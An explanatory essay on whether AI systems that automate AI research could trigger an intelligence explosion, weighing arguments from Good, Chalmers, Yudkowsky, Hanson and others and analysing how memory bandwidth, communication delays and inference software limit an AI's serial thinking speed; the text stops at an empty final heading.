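# Why faster chips and better algorithms speed up an AI thinker but not a human

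## What an AI researcher runs on and how it is made

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Its most dramatic predicted outcome is an "intelligence explosion", which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. People have always used tools to make better tools without causing such an acceleration. Those who expect AI to differ point out that an AI that does research is itself a product of AI research. Better chips and algorithms can change how fast it works, how many copies of it run and what it can do, but they don't change a human researcher's brain.

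METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's capabilities to later models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for development with no humans involved. It has been happening for years under the first definition, without much consequence, but may never happen under the other two. Most of the dispute is therefore about how strong the feedback is, and judging that requires knowing what an AI researcher physically consists of.

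### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. A computer converts text into numbers and passes them through these layers. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing units, and together the weights hold what the model has learned. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It does this over billions or trillions of examples.

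Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and often images and sound. A language model at this stage mostly learns to predict what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the answer, so no person has to judge it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

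Running the finished model is called inference. The model produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. The chips use the weights to calculate each token, add it to the text so far and repeat the process. Many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them solve harder problems but requires more calculation for every question. A model becomes an agent when it is given software that lets it run programs, read files and act on the results. An agent can work at a task for hours.

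For an AI researcher, thinking means producing tokens, and its speed depends on chips and the software that runs them. The amount of calculation the chips can supply is called compute. A company has a limited amount of compute at any moment and has to divide it among training new models, running experiments and running the models it already has.

The trained weights are a file that a company can load onto as many sets of chips as it owns, and every copy starts with all that the model has learned. The company pays for the training only once. A human expert's knowledge can't be copied this way, so each new expert needs decades of upbringing and schooling. Such copying is already routine. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), the leading companies acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents internally at any given time.

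Running more copies of an AI raises throughput, the total output of a given set of chips. It does not raise serial speed, which is how fast one copy gets through a single line of thought. A company could double its throughput while each copy still took as long as before to finish a proof or fix a bug.

### The research cycle

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the AI research that such agents would do into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that some change to a network's layers would let it learn the same material with less compute. She writes and debugs the code and collects a dataset. Then she trains a few small models with the change and a few without it, compares them, and tries to work out why they differ. The change may have helped only because of an unrelated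 setting, in which case she repeats the process. If the change keeps helping in enough of these trials, it goes into the full training run of the company's next model.

AI developers run many trials for each full training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went to experimental work, meaning training that did not directly shape the weights of any public product.

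Having the idea, writing the code and interpreting the results are thinking, which an AI researcher does by producing tokens, so a faster one finishes sooner. During an experiment or a full training run, the chips work through a set amount of calculation while the researcher, human or machine, waits. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that a full run can take three months or more. But large runs need watching and sometimes a quick intervention, and a researcher with better judgement about which experiments are worth running will wait for fewer of them.

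The speedup from faster thinking depends on how much of a researcher's time goes to waiting. In a hypothetical ten-day cycle with six days of thinking and four of waiting, a researcher who thinks ten times faster finishes in 4.6 days, a little over twice as fast as before. One who thinks infinitely fast still needs the four days. Some waiting is for people, and Pistillo and colleagues quote a statement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until a human responds.

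By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them and did a growing share of the research with only high-level supervision. People still set the broader research directions and made the most important decisions, such as whether to approve an expensive pretraining run. Much of the evidence for this comes from the companies' own reports.

### Good's inference and its missing premise

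The argument that a machine able to do this work would set off an explosion is sixty years old. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the statistician I. J. Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

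The first inference is hard to fault. If a machine outdoes every human at every intellectual task, and design is such a task, then it outdoes every human designer. The problem is the word "unquestionably", because Good has established that the machine can build something better than people can, but not how much better, how long the work takes, or whether the machine after that is as easy to build.

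In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a chain of systems in which each creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed margin. The chain continues only if every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, and Chalmers offers a hundredfold increase as an example of superintelligence. He also considers a case in which the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Each system is then still more intelligent than the last, but even an infinite chain levels off about 21% above the starting point.

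In other words, each round of improvement has to increase research capacity by a larger factor than the increase in work needed for the next round. That work grows as researchers use up the easier ideas. Suppose one round doubles the amount of research an AI workforce can do in a month. If the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it needs three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows even though the researchers are twice as productive.

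Good (1962) supposed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then reach a baby Newton and better. An intelligence explosion would require similarly small increases for the step beyond Newton and for the steps after that.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by David Thorstad, a philosopher who argues against the singularity hypothesis, compares growth in computer hardware with growth in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is real evidence that more input need not bring proportionately more performance. It is less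 clear how strongly the evidence counts against Good's argument, because the shape of the curve depends on the units. A steady rise in chess rating, for example, may be a modest gain or an enormous one, depending on what the chess player is used for. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

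He avoids the problem by dropping the general notion of intelligence. His argument needs only a capacity, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, in the sense that systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems with still more. For the present question, the natural candidate is skill at AI research, measured by research progress. A system could be mediocre at chess or at running a country and still contribute to its own improvement. An explosion in research skill would improve other abilities only to the extent that they depend on it.

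### Speed, number and ability

Good wrote about the quality of the machine's thought. Chalmers distinguishes this from two related ideas that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed in 1985. One is a speed explosion, in which faster machines design faster machines, and the other is a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. Together, the three ideas give the full claim that improvements in AI can make AI researchers faster, more numerous and more capable. Faster chips and better inference software produce each token sooner. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more copies. Better training yields a model that succeeds at tasks its predecessors could not do at all. In each case, the improved researchers then work on further improvements.

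Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, argued in 1996 that if computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, and the designers run on the computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months. These times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers observes that this is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky later disowned both the date he had derived and the argument from hardware trends. Measuring the whole design cycle in the designers' own time also assumes that every part of it speeds up when they do. Faster computers would speed up the designers' thinking, but not a factory or an experiment that has to run its course.

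Nobody knows how many extra AI researchers would match a given gain in ability. In their model of the feedback, Chan, Winter and colleagues treat a gain in inference efficiency as a proportional gain in the number of researchers, which seems reasonable enough when the chips stay the same. A gain in training efficiency gives a more capable researcher instead. To fit both into one equation, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, which they call potentially questionable. This may understate the value of capability, since they suggest that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Adding researchers also has limits, because they duplicate each other's work and some problems have to be solved in sequence.

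### The software route and the chip route

AI can help improve AI in two ways. It can help design better chips and make more of them, and the additional compute then trains and runs better AI. It can also improve the algorithms, data, code and organisation of the research while the chips stay the same. Software improvements alone can achieve a lot. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

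Software improvements take effect much sooner than hardware improvements. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost as soon as it has one, but a better chip design can't help until someone has manufactured the chips and built data centers to house them, which typically takes years. Chan, Winter and colleagues concentrate on software for this reason. Older versions of the argument often relied on processor speeds doubling steadily, though Chalmers already thought in 2010 that software was the larger obstacle to human-level AI.

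Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems alone can keep progress speeding up, with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff or training compute. They roughly estimated in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet that strong, though it seemed to be strengthening. No AI company has ever worked without growth in those inputs. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips, and compute has grown alongside software for as long as anyone has recorded either, so it is hard to tell how much of the past progress better software would have produced on its own.

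## Better tools for a researcher compared with a better researcher

Chip companies have used computers to design computers for decades, with each generation of chips helping engineers design the next. If this kind of feedback were enough to cause an explosion, the chip industry should have produced one by now. Some sceptics conclude that AI systems that help build AI systems won't produce one either. Whether they are right depends on how much of the work a better computer speeds up and how much still requires a person to think.

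### Intel as a self-improving system

The software engineer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in 2010, and Magnus Vinding quotes it in *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020). His example is the chip maker Intel, which uses large teams of people and computers to design its next processors. Faster processors run more detailed simulations and better design software, which takes over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each chip. Naam calls such an organisation a superhuman intelligence, because no unaided person could do what it does. It improves itself, but this hasn't led to runaway growth. Intel's percentage growth was slowing, and so was Google's. Naam attributes this to negative feedback, which he says slows even powerful positive feedback.

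Naam is right that machines already do parts of the job at a superhuman level. Vinding adds that designers in almost every technical field now depend on calculations no human could make. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion therefore has to explain why more of this help would cause one when the help so far has not.

The slowing growth of companies is weaker evidence, because a firm's revenue can level off when it runs out of customers, regardless of its engineers' productivity. Chip progress is a better test. Transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1972 to 2022, a fairly steady pace known as Moore's law, even though the engineers' own computers kept improving. If better computers greatly sped up chip design, the doubling time should have shortened, unless the design work was getting harder just as quickly.

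### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

Yudkowsky proposed a way to gauge this feedback in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Suppose Intel's engineers in 2008 had to work with computers from 1998, or instead received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they couldn't learn how to build them. Yudkowsky guessed that a doubling that normally took eighteen months might take nineteen with the old computers and seventeen with the new ones. He doubted that computing power was the bottleneck, since Intel probably spent little on it compared with salaries and factories.

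He then supposed that the engineers were human minds copied into software, running on the chips their own factories produced. Each doubling of chip speed would then halve the calendar time to the next, as in his 1996 argument. If these engineers received chips from six doublings ahead, but no new knowledge, their research would run 64 times as fast, while ordinary engineers given similar chips would save about a month.

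In Yudkowsky's notation, *y* is the time the engineers have experienced, *t* is calendar time, and *R*(*y*) is the chip speed they have reached after *y* years of their own time. Human engineers experience time at a constant rate, so *y* equals *t* and chip speed is *R*(*t*). For engineers who run on the chips, d*y*/d*t* = *R*(*y*), because faster chips give them more experienced time per calendar year. If *R* grows exponentially, *y* becomes infinite in a finite amount of calendar time, the same impossible result as in 1996.

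The equation is more useful for understanding obstacles. If chip progress stalls when the engineers think a hundred times as fast as a human, a stall that lasts ten years of their own time lasts about five weeks for everyone else. If *R* levels off permanently, the engineers reach the ceiling sooner but cannot go past it.

Yudkowsky made his scenario favorable to the uploaded engineers by assuming that their robots and sensors speed up with the chips and that their customers and investors run on the same chips. He called the scenario unrealistic and said it left out the more interesting possibility of smarter minds.

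A commenter named Jed, who said he had worked at Intel and spent two years in process engineering there, soon objected to the first half of the thought experiment. He replied that more computing power did speed up progress, probably almost in proportion. Engineers need realistic physical simulations to find the slowest paths through a chip, and better simulations let them design to finer margins. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't known how heavily the engineers relied on such simulations.

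But Jed's estimate doesn't imply runaway progress at Intel. He conservatively assumed that the extra computing power wouldn't help process development, the work of making smaller features on a chip, because much of that work consists of physical experiments. Process development also limits how many transistors fit on a chip. He added that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so the extra computing power had gone into harder designs. This would explain why progress stayed steady even though the engineers couldn't do without their design tools. Each improvement in the tools mostly offset the extra complexity of the next chip.

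### How much a better tool adds

A simple formula makes the comparison more exact. Let *H* be the amount of human thought that goes into research, *T* the quality of the tools, and *s* a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the work depends on the tools. Then

research effort = *H*^(1−*s*) × *T*^*s*

A 1% improvement in tools raises research effort by about *s*%. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and the number and speed of the researchers stay the same. Doubling the quality of the tools multiplies effort by 2^0.2, a gain of about 15%. Making the tools ten times better adds about 58%. To double research effort, the tools must become 32 times better, and the next doubling requires another factor of 32. If *s* is 1, human thought drops out of the formula, and doubling the quality of the tools doubles research effort.

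Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implies a very small *s*. If computer speed doubles every eighteen months, computers become about a hundred times faster in ten years. He expected this to speed up progress by only 6%, which gives an *s* of about 0.01. Jed's estimates imply an *s* close to 1 for chip design and 0 for process development. A single value for the whole company would have to combine the two, and would probably depend mostly on the slower stage.

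The formula also gives an optimistic estimate of what tools can do, because it assumes that better tools can always make up for less human thought. A person may have to do certain steps however good the tools are. If tools account for 20% of the time a project takes and people for the other 80%, even infinitely fast tools make the project only 1.25 times as fast. The table shows what a tenfold improvement in tools achieves under each assumption.

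| Tools' share of the work at the start | Research speed if tools can replace thought, as in the formula | Research speed if people must do the rest at their usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 7.9 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.8 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 10 times |

A machine can be far better than any human at its part of the job and still belong in the top row. Intel's simulators are better at arithmetic than any engineer, but this has little effect on the overall pace if the engineers spend most of the project deciding what to build. An AI that did all of the research would belong in the bottom row if nothing else held it up. Time spent waiting for an experiment to finish reduces the machine's share, just as time spent waiting for a person does.

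### Engelbart and the tools that improve tools

The economist Robin Hanson had put a similar challenge to Yudkowsky a few weeks earlier, in an exchange of blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool keeps most of the improvements for its own toolmakers and continues improving the tools until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this could work.

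His real-life test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for human thought, then led a skilled team that tried to build them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups seem better placed to pull ahead of everyone else. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

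Hanson doubted that a brief look at modern software would have saved Engelbart's project. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should take off when Engelbart's team couldn't.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had barely helped with the work that produced better tools. A text editor is easier to use than a typewriter, but the writer still has to come up with the sentences and arguments. An inventor who overlooks this might expect a 20% improvement and get 2%. In discussing the Intel case, Yudkowsky said that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips." The team also took most of its technology from outside. If a group produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, becoming 50% more productive adds just 0.5% to that progress.

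He compared the situation to a person with a $100,000 salary who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. Their income rises once, then stays flat. If they reinvested most of the interest, the growth would compound. An optimising compiler, a program that makes code run faster, is like the single bond. It can speed itself up once, but the faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements.

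This is a good explanation of why Engelbart failed, but it answers only part of Hanson's challenge. A large population of AI researchers might supply many of the small insights that Engelbart's team lacked. It would be harder for them to supply the insights that come from users in hospitals, factories and offices, though AI research probably needs fewer of these than most technologies do. An AI company also buys its chips from others and draws on published research, so much of its progress comes from outside the company.

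Hanson also objected to the mathematics. He pointed out that a loop in which each factor helps the next can grow without accelerating, and that Yudkowsky's equation left out features that even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that some loops fizzle. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the central question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which roughly means how much additional thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it already has to improve itself.

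### Civilisation as the thing that improves itself

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, extended the argument from companies to civilisation. He wrote that people's ability to solve problems lies mainly in their shared tools and knowledge, including books, mathematics, computers and the internet, and that these tools have long helped to improve one another. He argued that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, so better brains would make no more difference than earlier technologies that extended human intelligence. He also claimed that all this self-improvement had produced only linear progress. For example, he thought physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years.

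In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, Yudkowsky objected most strongly to Chollet's claim about brains. He imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but could work only on computers, with no new physics or biology experiments. Chollet's view implies that AI would advance no faster. Yudkowsky guessed that it would advance perhaps 50 times as fast, because the researchers would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. He thought that making the computers a thousand times faster instead, with the researchers unchanged, would speed up progress by at most a factor of five.

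These are guesses, but they fit the formula if it includes a third factor for everything that neither change speeds up. A factor of 50 from a thousandfold increase implies an exponent of about 0.57 for human thought, and a factor of five implies about 0.23 for computers. If the exponents add up to 1, about 0.2 is left for the rest. By these estimates, faster thinking helps far more than faster computers, though neither alone comes close to a thousandfold gain. Chollet's argument works only if the exponent on thought is near zero, and he gives no observation that shows this.

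Yudkowsky's argument about the record of science is stronger. He broadly accepts that recent progress has been roughly linear, and blames this mostly on human bureaucracies. He also points out that human brains can't hold all the accumulated knowledge and that every newborn has to start learning from scratch. An AI that can copy what it has learned doesn't have to relearn it. But progress may also be slow because discoveries have become harder to make, and an AI would face that difficulty too. Over the centuries, better tools have also fed larger populations, which had more inventors, so past progress doesn't show how much the tools contributed by themselves.

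Chollet also makes the more general claim that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential growth. Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially. This refutes the claim as stated, but an economy that grows by a steady 3% a year isn't exploding. The example shows that positive feedback can offset obstacles well enough to keep the growth rate steady, but not that it can make the rate rise.

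Chollet also argued that it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI, so no single AI could build a better one by itself. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned about it. A single system can evidently outdo the accumulated work of many people, but Go suits a machine unusually well because it can play against itself very quickly and the rules settle who has won. An AI researcher can test small changes to a program in a similar way, but it may need weeks and many chips to find out whether an idea works in a large model.

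### The part left at human speed

Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. They argue that AI research may be different because AI systems replace people in a growing share of the tasks, so each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the research. This corresponds to moving down the rows of the table, where a tenfold improvement speeds up research only a little while people do most of the work, but nearly tenfold once they do almost none.

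As Naam says, design software has also been taking over engineers' tasks for decades. But the engineers moved on to larger designs and new problems, so there was still plenty of work for humans. The same could happen in AI research, with people turning to checking results and choosing directions. Anthropic says that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human. That would put a single session in the top row, where a model ten times as fast finishes the work only 1.2 times as fast. The company can run other sessions in the meantime, so its research as a whole may speed up much more. The argument for an explosion depends on AI systems also taking over the checking and choosing, at least for long enough to build several better generations.

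Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest imagining today's human researchers ten times fewer or slower to show how much progress depends on them. AI progress would probably slow dramatically. This is the Intel experiment applied to people instead of their computers. It is good evidence that brains matter, but it can't show how much ten times more or faster researchers would add. Removing something essential can do more harm than adding the same amount does good, as the chip designers' simulations illustrate.

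Vinding doubts that people are the main bottleneck. He argues that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run into limits on hardware production and energy. A company taking the software route would reach those limits only when improvements ran out or required more experiments than its existing chips could run.

Even full automation wouldn't guarantee acceleration if the design work grows too quickly. In a later post, which the essayist Gwern quotes, Naam calculated what would happen if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grew with the square of how intelligent it is. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, and the process would die out.

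The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with Naam's own example, in which a team has just built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. If the AI does twice as much design work in the same time, it can handle a design twice as difficult, and the square-root rule gives a successor about 1.4 times as intelligent as the AI, or 2.8 times as intelligent as the team. The next is about 3.4 times as intelligent as the team, and the one after that 3.7. If every generation gets the same amount of time and starts its design from scratch, the sequence levels off at four times the team's intelligence. Naam's assumption therefore still rules out an explosion, but it allows several generations of improvement. If difficulty grew more slowly than intelligence, the improvement could continue indefinitely.

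## How chips and inference software set an AI's thinking speed

Naam's example gives every generation of designers the same amount of time. But designers that run on chips could finish sooner whenever the chips or the software improved. How much sooner depends on what a chip does to produce a token and what slows it down.

### Producing one token

An AI chip has arithmetic units, which multiply and add numbers, and a separate memory, which stores the model's weights. To produce a token, the chip works through the model's layers in order. It reads each layer's weights from memory, multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text so far, and passes the results to the next layer. The final layer gives a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The chip can't start on the following token until the software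 has picked this one, because the calculation depends on that choice. It then has to read the weights again, because the fast storage next to the arithmetic units holds only a tiny part of a large model.

Reading the weights usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. The speed of a single copy on one chip therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory per second. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate the upper limit with a simple formula:

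tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Take a model with 70 billion weights that occupy one byte each, or 70 GB in all. The chip must read all the weights to produce each token. NVIDIA's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so each pass takes about 21 milliseconds and the chip can produce at most 48 tokens a second. The newer B200 reads 8 terabytes a second, which raises the limit to 114. Each token also needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. An H100 can do up to two quadrillion a second at this precision, so the arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the 21 milliseconds, so doubling their speed would gain almost nothing.

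Real systems are slower than the formula suggests. The chip stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token, but it has to read this cache at each step. For Llama 3 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache reaches about 43 GB when the text is 128,000 tokens long. Reading the cache along with the weights would cut the B200's limit from 114 tokens a second to about 71. An agent that keeps all its notes in the text therefore slows down as it works through a long task.

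The formula can also underestimate speed, because some models use only part of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion for any one token. At one byte per weight, this raises the H100's limit from 72 tokens a second to 260.

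### Software that raises the limit

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, so the chip has less to read. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes the model a quarter of the size and raises the limit on its speed fourfold. Memory bandwidth rose by about as much over two generations of NVIDIA chips, from the A100 to the B200. Rounding the weights can make a model worse, although Patel and Singh describe methods that lose little accuracy even at three or four bits. This gain can't be repeated many times, because a four-bit weight has few bits left to remove.

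Speculative decoding uses the chip's idle arithmetic units. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so the chip reads the large model's weights only once. The software compares the probabilities that the two models give each guess. It keeps the guesses before the first one that fails the comparison, then replaces that one with a token drawn from a corrected set of probabilities. The correction makes every possible text exactly as likely as if the large model had worked alone.

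Suppose the small model guesses four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of passing. The large model then yields about three tokens per pass instead of one, though the time spent running the small model offsets part of the gain. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates that speculative decoding with this acceptance rate makes Llama 3 70B about two-thirds faster at a fixed cost per token and doubles the speed of the larger Llama 3.1 405B. An AI researcher that found a better method of this kind would think faster on the chips it already had.

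### Spreading one copy over many chips

Companies run large models on several chips at once, partly because the weights and caches don't fit on one. Each chip then reads only its own share of the weights, which saves time. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and they can't start the next step until they have done so.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and Erdil counts four exchanges in each, or 320 per token. By his figures, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, and starting the calculation that goes with it takes another 4. These delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token, so without speculative decoding, one copy couldn't produce more than about 290 tokens a second even if the chips could read the weights instantly.

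With the other delays included, Erdil's model gives a maximum of 189 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, even with speculative decoding. Reaching that speed takes 24 chips, and adding more would slow the copy down because exchanges among more chips take longer. He concludes that communication delays limit large-scale inference more than memory bandwidth does. In his simplified formula for large systems, halving the size of the weights raises the top speed by only about a quarter, whereas on a single chip it would double the limit. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) also recommends work on memory and communication delays rather than on more arithmetic.

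Better engineering could make these delays much shorter. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the distance between nearby chips explains very little of a delay of several microseconds. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from NVIDIA's research division, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) assume that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds and leave out software overheads. Their model gives 776 tokens a second for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips. Erdil's model gives at most 122 for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, and most of the gap arises because Erdil assumes longer delays. Davies and colleagues think that hardware could exceed 2,000 tokens a second for one user, but that 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

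Companies have delivered speeds much lower than these projections. Erdil cites 2024 figures from Artificial Analysis, which tracks commercial AI services. Among services without specialised chips, the fastest ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second and the much smaller Llama 3 8B at about 400. The chip company Groq goes faster by keeping the weights on the processor, where each chip can read about 80 terabytes a second. But a Groq chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 576 chips in about nine racks. Patel and Singh report about 300 tokens a second per user for this system, roughly ten times the speed on H100s.

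Newer generations of ordinary chips have sped up a single copy of an AI less than one might expect from their specifications. Erdil compares NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 and finds that each generation raised the speed at a fixed cost per token by only about 25%. Each generation also halved the number of chips a copy needed. Much of the benefit has therefore been the ability to run more copies.

### One fast copy or many slower ones

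A chip can work on many conversations at once, which engineers call batching. It reads each weight once and uses it for every conversation in the batch, so the arithmetic units spend less time idle. In the 70 GB example, it would take a batch of about 300 conversations for the arithmetic to take as long as the reading. If each conversation still ran at 48 tokens a second, the H100 would produce about 14,000 tokens a second in total. But a single H100 can't hold the caches for that many conversations. It has 80 GB of memory, and the 10 GB left after the weights fits the caches of only about seven conversations of 4,000 tokens each. Systems with more chips have more room, but reading all the caches still slows every conversation.

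Mixture-of-experts models lose some of their advantage in a batch, because different conversations use different experts. If each token uses a random quarter of the expert weights, a batch of eight tokens uses about 90% of them on average, so the chip has to read nearly the whole model.

A company therefore has to trade serial speed against throughput. The table gives the speeds Davies and colleagues calculate for Llama 3 405B with texts of 4,000 tokens.

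| Chips | Top speed for one user (tokens per second) | Maximum total output (tokens per second) | Speed for each user at maximum total output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 | 17,000 | 43 |
| 32 | 290 | 84,000 | 31 |
| 128 | 776 | 337,000 | 28 |

With 128 chips, the company could run one researcher at 776 tokens a second or about 12,000 researchers at 28 each. Together, the 12,000 would produce over 400 times as much text, but each would take 28 times as long to finish the same chain of reasoning. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a milder trade-off in an actual system, where increasing simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. If the chips cost the same to run in both cases, they produced 2.6 times as many tokens per second for six times as many requests, so each request ran at a little under half its former speed.

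Whether it is better to run many slow copies of an AI or one fast copy depends on the work. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, contrasts adding up a long list of numbers with calculating the paths of three bodies under gravity. Many processors can share the addition by summing pairs, then pairs of those sums, and so on. The paths have to be calculated step by step because each position depends on the previous one. AI research includes both kinds of work. A company could give a hundred unrelated bugs to a hundred slow copies, but a long proof might need one fast copy.

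Most AI services run at speeds that suit people. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), interactive services typically aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second. A person reading along would gain little from anything faster, but an AI doing research could use the extra speed.

### How fast people think, speak and read

People speak at around 150 words a minute and read silently at around 240, or four words a second. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a model that produces 48 tokens a second writes nine times as fast as a person reads. The model reads even faster than it writes, because all the words of a document are available at the start and the chips can process many of them together, using each weight for the whole group. A person needs about five hours to read a 75,000-word book, but a few chips can process it in under a minute.

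These comparisons count words, but people don't do all their thinking in words. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister use a broader measure and estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries about one bit because English is predictable. By the same measure, a model that writes 48 tokens a second conveys roughly 200 bits a second.

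Critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does, including the processing for vision, balance and muscle control. This makes 10 bits a second a poor measure of the brain's total computation. It is a better guide to how quickly a person can make deliberate choices or set out an argument, which matters more for research. But the model does not necessarily think twenty times as fast as a person, because it may write a page of reasoning to reach something that a mathematician sees at once.

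A faster computer doesn't change any of these human rates. Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that even a direct link between brain and computer wouldn't remove the brain's limits. The artificial part of such a mind could keep growing, but the biological part would contribute less and less.

### More tokens for each problem

A model that produces tokens faster may still take longer to answer. Patel and Singh note that models that reason step by step use many more tokens per question. Suppose an older model answers in 2,000 tokens at 48 tokens a second, which takes 42 seconds. Its successor produces tokens more than twice as fast, at 114 a second, but uses 20,000 of them, so the user waits almost three minutes, about four times as long.

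Tokens per second is a poor measure of progress between models. The time needed to finish a given task to a given standard is better. But longer answers aren't evidence that the feedback is weakening, because the extra tokens often produce a better result. A successor that solves a problem the older model never could has saved time, however long it takes. For easier problems, the company can limit the successor's reasoning or keep using the older model. Long chains of reasoning also make serial speed more valuable, because when each step depends on the last, dividing a chain among several copies doesn't finish it sooner.

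### Doublings that bring the next one closer

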